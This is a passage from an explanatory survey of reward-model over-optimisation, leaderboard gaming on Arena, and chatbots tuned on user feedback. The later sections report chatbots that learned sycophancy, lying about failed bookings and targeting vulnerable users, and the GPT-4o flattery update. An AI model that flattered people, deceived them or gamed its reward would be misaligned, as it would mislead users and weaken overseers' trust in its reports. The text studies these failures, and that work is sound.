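Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained reward models on real human preferences and found that the models were more diverse the earlier they diverged. Five models that had differed since pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text, worked better together than five that shared it. In one best-of-n test of summaries, an evaluating model preferred the selected summary to the starting model's 90% of the time with the more diverse group, 87% with the less diverse one and 85% with a single reward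 model.

Even the more diverse reward models shared some mistakes, which reinforcement learning exploited. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training, about 50% of the assistant's answers were. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer details that could be wrong.

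A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shows why adding more models eventually stops helping. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Five models cut the variance to a fifth if they are uncorrelated, but only to 0.6σ² if their correlation is 0.5. That is the same reduction as 1.7 independent models would give, and even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would only match two independent ones.

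Disagreement between the models cannot reveal an error they all share. If every model adds one point for a list, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better, so outside evidence is needed to tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab point out that a stronger model used as the outside judge has its own errors, which look exactly like errors shared by all the models it is checking. They recommend two outside judges whose errors are independent, such as a model and an exact checker.

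### How much pressure a dataset can support

More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimise, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much safer. In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. The largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, in nats. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

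This result comes from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant. The dataset records which answer is better in each of M pairs chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the answers' quality.

If optimisation moves a model to a divergence of K nats from one that ignores quality, the model can gain at most σ√(2K) on average.

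The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and they reveal nothing about the quality of any other answer. No method can therefore do better than choosing the best of those 2pM. The best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, which gives a maximum gain of

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

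To show that a developer can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues described a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which takes roughly M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. For large M and K, the gain it guarantees is within a factor of about √2 of the maximum. The same pattern of growth holds if the labels are noisy in a standard way.

The result implies that developers should let K grow in step with log(pM). They miss some improvement if they stop sooner. Much beyond that point, the data cannot support further improvement, and the reward model's errors can do more harm. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many samples. The rule does not give an exact stopping point, because developers don't know p and the upper and lower limits differ.

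It also implies steeply diminishing returns. If p is 1, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A language model then wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers found each reward model's peak average gold score across all numbers of samples. The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks each growth curve explained (R²) under best-of-n sampling. The noise reversed about a third of the labels.

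| Growth with M | 0.6 billion parameters, clean labels | 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 1.7 billion, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.743 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.511 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the logarithm is much weaker, although statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger reward models with clean labels. The number of prompts also rose with dataset size, from two to 1,000, so part of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts.

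The theorem limits the gain but does not imply a fall. With the ideal reward model in the proof, extra divergence brings no gain but does no harm. Real reward models make imperfect use of their data, so their results can fall below the ceiling. The researchers located each peak using gold scores, which an ordinary developer doesn't have. They leave testing with human preferences, and training models instead of sampling from them, to future work.

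### Retraining the reward model each round

A developer can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. These cover the kinds of answers the language model has learned to write, on which the old reward model is least reliable.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit of training in several rounds. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score should rise by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, using four rounds instead of one would raise the score from 4.2 to 7.7. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula must fail if the rounds become too short.

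Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters, then optimised the language model against it. They compared several ways of carrying work forward:

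| What to carry forward | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | The latest one, a combination of all their scores, or one model with their parameters averaged | Little difference |
| Language model | Restart from the original, continue from the last round, or blend the two | Restarting was most reliable |

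The gap between the metric and the gold score shrank with each round. In the first round the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Part of the benefit of keeping every comparison comes from having more data. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than in the first round, so fresh data help even when the amount stays the same.

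Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Combining reward models was more worthwhile when Wolf and colleagues used larger ones, with 160 million parameters.

Continuing from the previous round's language model worked badly because the damage from that round carried over. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models had improved. Blending produced steady gains but did not catch up with restarting. However, restarting discards what the language model had learned, which limits how far it can eventually improve.

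Three rounds of retraining a reward model may be too few to remove a bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes an experiment in which reward training amplified a bias in a model's answers. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1 made little difference in the second and third rounds. The bias grew more slowly in the fourth round and was largely under control only in the fifth, by which time the new comparisons contained less of it. Answer quality also improved less in the later rounds.

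Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can even make its errors worse. The language model writes the answers on which the next reward model trains, so it influences how it will later be scored. Ordinary training ignores this influence. If the language model concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates, the feedback on those answers can reinforce the error. In small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the goal. The researchers propose a penalty based on how the language model's answers would shift the next reward model. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, this penalty produced better answers than ordinary retraining.

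Wolf's reward models improved from round to round even though they were a hundredth the size of the gold model, so a simple reward model does not always lead to this kind of collapse. Keeping old comparisons and restarting the language model probably helped, since both limit how much the latest answers affect the next round.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is itself trained on a limited set of human judgements, and optimisation may lead a language model to write text very unlike the text that people judged. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) describe this problem in unusual detail in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right for 79% of held-out pairs, but all of those stories were written by people.

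They used this gold model to compare two kinds of smaller reward model, one that writes out its reasoning before choosing between stories and one that chooses immediately. The reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but language models trained with the immediate ones reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. Accuracy on held-out data is therefore an unreliable metric for choosing which reward model to train with.

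It is unclear whether people would also have preferred the winning stories. Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, and it chose those from the immediate reward models in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Someone who read ten of them would notice the repetition, but a gold model cannot penalise it when comparing only two stories at a time.

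Gold models may also make over-optimisation look milder than it is, because they often share a model family or training data with the reward models they are used to check, and so may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues measured more over-optimisation with an evaluator that had never seen the reward models' preference data than with one trained on it.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that researchers keep using gold models because people cannot score outputs quickly enough to follow a training run. The tests on human preference data and GPT-4's judgements make it unlikely that the rise and fall in gold scores is an artefact of the method. But the divergence at which a gold score peaks is much less likely to hold for human ratings.

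Even a gold model that perfectly predicted human judgements would miss cases where the judgements are wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. A gold model trained on those judgements would have given the hand a high score, so the experiment would have shown no over-optimisation.

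## Developers competing on public leaderboards, 2023–2026

Since 2023, developers have used Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, to learn what people actually prefer, which a reward model only predicts. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. The press and the AI industry take its rankings seriously, so developers have a reason to raise the score for its own sake. They can also test several versions of a model there privately and publish only one.

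### From votes to a score

A visitor to the site types a question, and two randomly chosen models answer it without revealing their names. The visitor then votes for one answer or declares a tie. Counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents, so Arena uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way of rating players from the results of their games. It gives each model a strength θ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

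θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

Arena finds the model strengths, θ, that best fit all the votes and reports each one as a score of 1000 + 400 log₁₀ θ. The predicted result of a matchup depends only on the gap between the two models' scores.

| Gap in score | Higher model's share of wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model that leads another by 100 points still loses more than a third of their contests. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes.

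### Many private versions, one public score

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It combined records of 2 million votes and covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) identified 64 unannounced models from ten providers on Chatbot Arena. The study collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025, asking the anonymous models in them who had made them. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. The study found none from academic laboratories. Some of these attributions may be wrong because they rely on the models' own answers.

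A provider that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best is doing best-of-n selection on whole models. Singh and colleagues simulated how much this raises a score. The main text and appendix of their paper give a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, but a summary box gives about 100 points from ten. The box seems to be left over from an earlier draft.

The size of the benefit depends on how much the versions really differ. Suppose a provider tests 50 versions, each with 3,000 votes, and their true scores have a standard deviation of s. The highest of 50 standard normal draws averages about 2.25, so the winner's score will exceed the average version's by

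2.25 × √(s² + 6.3²).

Part of that lead is real and part is luck.

| Spread of true scores, s | Winner's lead over the average version | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical versions) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The paper's appendix gives different figures for the first and last rows, 18 and 56 points, because it uses an approximation that overstates the highest of 50 draws. More votes would shrink the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from picking a version Arena's voters prefer. That preference is the only sense in which the second part is real, and a provider that enters a single version can't pick among several. In another simulation, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because only the weaker one's provider could pick from several versions.

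Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, and a provider free to choose would have published the higher-scoring version.

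### Learning from the voters' questions

Providers that run their own models also receive every question Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Past questions are useful to providers because some recur. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To test how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using another language model as the judge.

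| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Wins more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. The gains appear to come from training on the test task. The results do not show that the models became worse in general, since MMLU tests knowledge and most Arena visitors want something else from a chatbot.

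Arena also retires models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older questions. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%, so a retired model that was good at Russian would probably be scored too low.

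### Arena's reply

Arena welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed much of the study. The table sets its main objections beside the evidence.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points | The researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. After 50 tests and 3,000 votes the gain is about 11 points, and it disappears as new votes arrive | Right about luck. Gains from choosing between versions that really differ do not disappear |
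| Identical models can get different scores | The margins of error overlap | Right, though a provider could still publish the luckier copy |
| Large companies get special treatment | Any provider can test as many versions as the site has room for, and Cohere had tested nine in 2025 | Some of Cohere's tests were for this study. It is unclear how many small providers knew they could do the same |
| The testing policy was unstated | Arena had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 | Arena also promised to say explicitly in future that providers may test several versions |
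| Arena data can improve results by 112% | ArenaHard uses no human votes | Right. Nobody outside the companies has measured the effect on Arena itself |
| Open models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard | The figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download. With them it is 40.9% | The paper now counts both kinds, and its shares of the data add up to 38.6% |

Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. This is a fair defence of the real part of the gain if Arena's voters want what other users want. It doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, because a leaderboard that compares one company's best of 27 models with another's only entry partly ranks companies by how much they tested.

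The site has since changed several of its rules. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in September, any score based on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes come in, which addresses scores that were high by luck. The site now keeps a public list of retired models and, Arena says, shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold. It has also moved towards showing all public models about equally often, whereas the 2025 policy favoured those with high scores.

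The researchers' two main demands were that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and that it limit how many versions a provider can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a provider test several private versions and sends the results only to that provider. Singh and colleagues repeated their findings on private testing at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, after Arena had replied.

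Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cohere sells models that compete with those at the top of the leaderboard, and Arena is now a business that reports annualised revenue of $100 million. The arithmetic of selecting the best-scoring version doesn't depend on either company, but the size of the effect depends on how much a provider's private versions truly differ, and only Arena and the providers have the scores needed to estimate that.

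### Llama 4 and answers that please voters

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the LMArena leaderboard. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who then downloaded the public version noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on LMArena.

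LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves (The Decoder, 2025). It said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to AiNews, the public version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was tuned for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But readers could not tell from the leaderboard that the scored model was different from the one they could download.

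Voters did like the experimental version, so new votes would not have corrected this score, but readers used it to judge a different model. To address this, Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a provider that wants a score listed before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and to release it within two weeks. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score.

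The episode also raised the question of what voters reward. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had already introduced an adjustment for style, covering answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The method adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model, estimates how many points each difference is worth to voters, and subtracts those points. For example, suppose one model beats another 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points. If 50 of those points come from its longer answers, its adjusted lead is 50 points, which corresponds to winning 57% of the time.

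An adjustment like this can correct only for the features on its list, and the original list did not include emojis or a friendly tone. It can also overcorrect. Some answers are longer because they are more complete, and no one can tell from the votes alone whether people liked the length or the content.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes similar corrections in May 2026, after Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to.

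Arena has since added rankings that use users' behaviour as well as votes, and has had to fix these too. One score for AI agents measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that made none earned nothing. In September 2026 Arena began counting every turn it could judge, so that models also earn credit for getting something right the first time.

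Dishonest voters can also distort the rankings. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. Many models near the top have similar scores, so a small change in score can move a model several places. Chatbot Arena limits votes from each internet address and tries to detect bots and suspicious voters. The paper tested several defences and concluded that the site needed to keep improving them. The simulations show what an attacker could do, but they are not evidence that any developer has done it.

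### Datasets as voters

On leaderboards that use fixed questions, a developer can train a model on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to come first. They treated the benchmark as an election in which the models are candidates and each dataset is a voter that ranks them. Training on a dataset is like bribing that voter to rank the developer's model first.

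Whether a developer can take first place by improving a model on only a few datasets depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. Suppose it averages ten datasets, and the leader averages 80% while another model averages 70%. The second model needs more than 100 additional percentage points across the ten datasets to pass the leader. If it scores 40% on two of them, a developer can train it to 100% on those two, gain 120 points and take first place.

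*Mean win rate* is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Under this rule, going from 40% to 100% on a dataset earns no more than narrowly beating the previous best, so a developer can't make up for a deficit across the whole benchmark with huge gains on a few datasets.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of datasets that would put a model first, for each model on two benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks on which a public leaderboard had scored 4,507 models. The table gives the number for the median model.

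| How the leaderboard combines datasets | MMLU, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Head-to-head majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the head-to-head rule, a model comes first if it matches or beats every rival on at least half of the datasets.

Finding the smallest set of datasets under mean win rate is NP-hard in general, but this gives little protection in practice because ordinary software can solve the problem exactly for benchmarks of this size.

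Models that already score well need less help to reach first place, and are also the most likely to compete for it. On MMLU, training on at most five subjects would have been enough for 14% of the models to reach first place when ranked by average score, and for 5% when ranked by mean win rate. With only 22 models, those percentages represent three models and one model, respectively.

These counts assume that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and never harms its results elsewhere. In practice, leaked data may help only partly and may make other results worse, so developers who cheat this way would usually need more datasets than the table shows.

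A drawback of mean win rate is that a model's score depends on which other models are on the list, so adding a third model can change the order of the first two. HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, used mean win rate at first but chose average scores for a new version in 2025, partly for this reason. Leaderboard operators have to balance resistance to cheating against keeping the meaning of a score the same from month to month.

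### Hidden tests and what each round reveals

Even a developer that never uses the test data can neglect everything a leaderboard leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The goal is to raise a model's average performance on all the tasks that matter to society, weighted by importance. The evaluator can test only some of those tasks, and the developer may know of others.

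If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues proved that for any scoring rule the evaluator publishes, there is some possible set of important tasks for which the resulting model falls short of the best one.

The evaluator can do better by keeping its tasks hidden and drawing the test from them at random. The developer must then prepare for everything it thinks the evaluator might test. Suppose four tasks matter equally, but the evaluator has tests for only two. The developer has 4 units of effort, and its score on each task is the square root of the effort it puts into that task.

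| | Effort on the tested tasks | Effort on the other two | Average test score | Average on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests | 2 each | 0 each | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Hidden tests, all four thought equally likely | 1 each | 1 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hiding the tests lowers the developer's score on the metric but improves its performance on the actual goal, because the developer overestimates how many tests the evaluator has. If it knew there were only two, it would ignore the other tasks, as it does when the tests are public.

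In general, the loss from using a hidden test is at most 4B times the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between what the developer expects and what really matters. B is the largest possible difference between any two models on a single task, so it is also the largest possible loss on the goal.

A test with one random task is very noisy, and a leaderboard based on it would jump around. Using k tasks divides the variance of the score by roughly k, but it also shows the developer k tasks each round. Hardt and colleagues had warned that secret rules leak. Truong and colleagues put a limit on the damage this can do. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and updates them on each test it sees, the loss after t rounds is at most

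4B × kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks in all. The fraction is the weight that the developer gives to the tests it has seen, against a starting belief worth N observations. The table shows this limit for 1,000 tasks.

| Rounds | One task a round | Ten tasks a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004B | 0.04B |
| 10 | 0.04B | 0.36B |
| 33 | 0.13B | 0.99B |
| 100 | 0.36B | 2.00B |

With ten tasks a round, the limit passes B after about 33 rounds, or about eight months on a weekly leaderboard. The loss can never be greater than B, so from then on the formula gives no useful limit. With one task a round, the limit would take more than six years to pass B, but the standard deviation of the scores would be about three times as large.

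This is a limit on the harm, not a forecast. Leakage does harm only because the evaluator's tasks are not a fair sample of what matters. If they were, a developer that learned to predict them would be learning what to work on.

For the same reason, new questions help only if they are of the right kind. Fresh questions about the same subjects stop a developer from memorising answers, but the developer can still learn which subjects to neglect. Truong and colleagues' remedy is to move the tests towards the gaps:

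1. Find a task that matters more than its share of the tests, for example from users' complaints about a model that had scored well.
2. Move a fraction ρ of the testing to that task and similar ones.
3. Draw the next hidden test from the new mixture.
4. Return to step 1.

In their analysis, the upper limit on the harm from the original imbalance is multiplied by 1 − ρ each round, apart from some error in finding the gaps. If ρ is 0.1, the limit falls to about a third of its original value after ten rounds and a tenth after 22. As the tests come to resemble what matters, a developer that predicts them perfectly loses its reason to neglect anything important.

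The researchers simulated 200 rounds with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator initially knew only the 90 tasks that used four of them. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when each test contained more tasks. When the evaluator corrected the mixture at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then shrank. The loss was largest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

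Real evaluators may struggle to correct their tests quickly enough. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year. Hidden tests are also harder for outsiders to check, so a developer that does badly on one may be unable to find out whether the test was fair.

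## Chatbots tuned on user feedback, 2024–2026

A company with a popular chatbot can tune it on feedback from its own users as well as from Arena's voters. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, keep talking or leave. This feedback costs almost nothing and comes from the people the chatbot is supposed to help. But the chatbot talks to those people before they rate it, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to influence them instead of helping them. The best-known result is *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief or praising a bad plan.

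### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user feedback could do, without exposing real people to it. They had language models play the users in four kinds of conversation and trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the simulated users' ratings.

| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
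|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as to keep drinking | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Say that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action, which then went well | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

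In each round, simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated version. The original chatbot had been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Harmful behaviour also appeared in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

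At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that these replies could win over only a minority, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the profiles did not say that anyone was gullible.

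Even such a small group matters if the chatbot can limit harmful replies to it. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by 3 points for 2% of users and lowers it by 3 points for the rest. Giving everyone harmful replies would reduce the average rating by 2.88 points, but giving them only to the 2% would raise it by 0.06 points. That gain is tiny, but the average rating includes no penalty for the harm that would offset it.

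The researchers tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped, but it also changed what the chatbot learned. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the screen caught most harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned from the borderline ones that got through.

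Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after training. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did not make the therapy chatbot less harmful.

This experiment shows that the problem can arise, but not how often it does. The booking system always failed, for example, and Williams and colleagues accept that other parts of the set-up were unrealistic too. Their argument assumes only that a few real users reward replies that harm them, and that these users' conversations contain signs that identify them. Paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

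### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and added more recent data.

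Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the two scores are added, the flattering answer wins by 1.6 to 1.5.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
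|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 |

If one change moves a quarter of the weight to users' ratings, the honest answer still scores higher, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. With two such changes together, the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, though none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

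The A/B test was a poor check on the new training signal because it relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. A chatbot that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

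The company also changed how it approves updates. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results were good. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Times also reported, according to The Decoder, that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises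 during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died.

Those cases do not show what the April update did. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, lists strange emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March among the first warning signs. In them, users described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. These conversations took place before the new thumbs-up signal was released, so it cannot have caused them.

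Return rates can influence a model even if no reward signal includes them. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that a company that releases only the changes that pass a retention test is in effect training on retention, whatever its reasons for making those changes. This selection is slow, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But it affects every part of the product, and fixing the reward signals would not remove it.

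### When optimisation increases agreement

OpenAI judged the cause within days of the failure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows more exactly when training on a reward model makes a chatbot agree with false beliefs.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the chatbot agrees with it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. In the simplest case, the reward model gives every agreeing answer one score and every correcting answer another. Standard training with a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of agreement by

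e^(k × gap),

where the gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and k is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the developer loosens the penalty.

| Pressure k | Share agreeing if the gap is +0.5 | Share agreeing if the gap is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |

Training against a reward model can make a chatbot more or less sycophantic, depending on whether the reward model scores answers that agree with a user's false claim higher than answers that don't. If the chatbot almost never agrees with false claims to begin with, moderate optimization changes little. When scores vary within each group of answers, the difference between the group averages determines whether sycophancy rises or falls only under light optimization. Under heavy optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the chatbot more sycophantic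 even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above accuracy by adding a user's wrong suggestion, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that gave in had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

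The bias presumably comes from the people whose judgements trained the reward models. Raters may prefer supportive answers, or they may share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared false beliefs distort ratings most when people rate answers to their own questions, as they do with a thumbs-up button, but they have not tested this.

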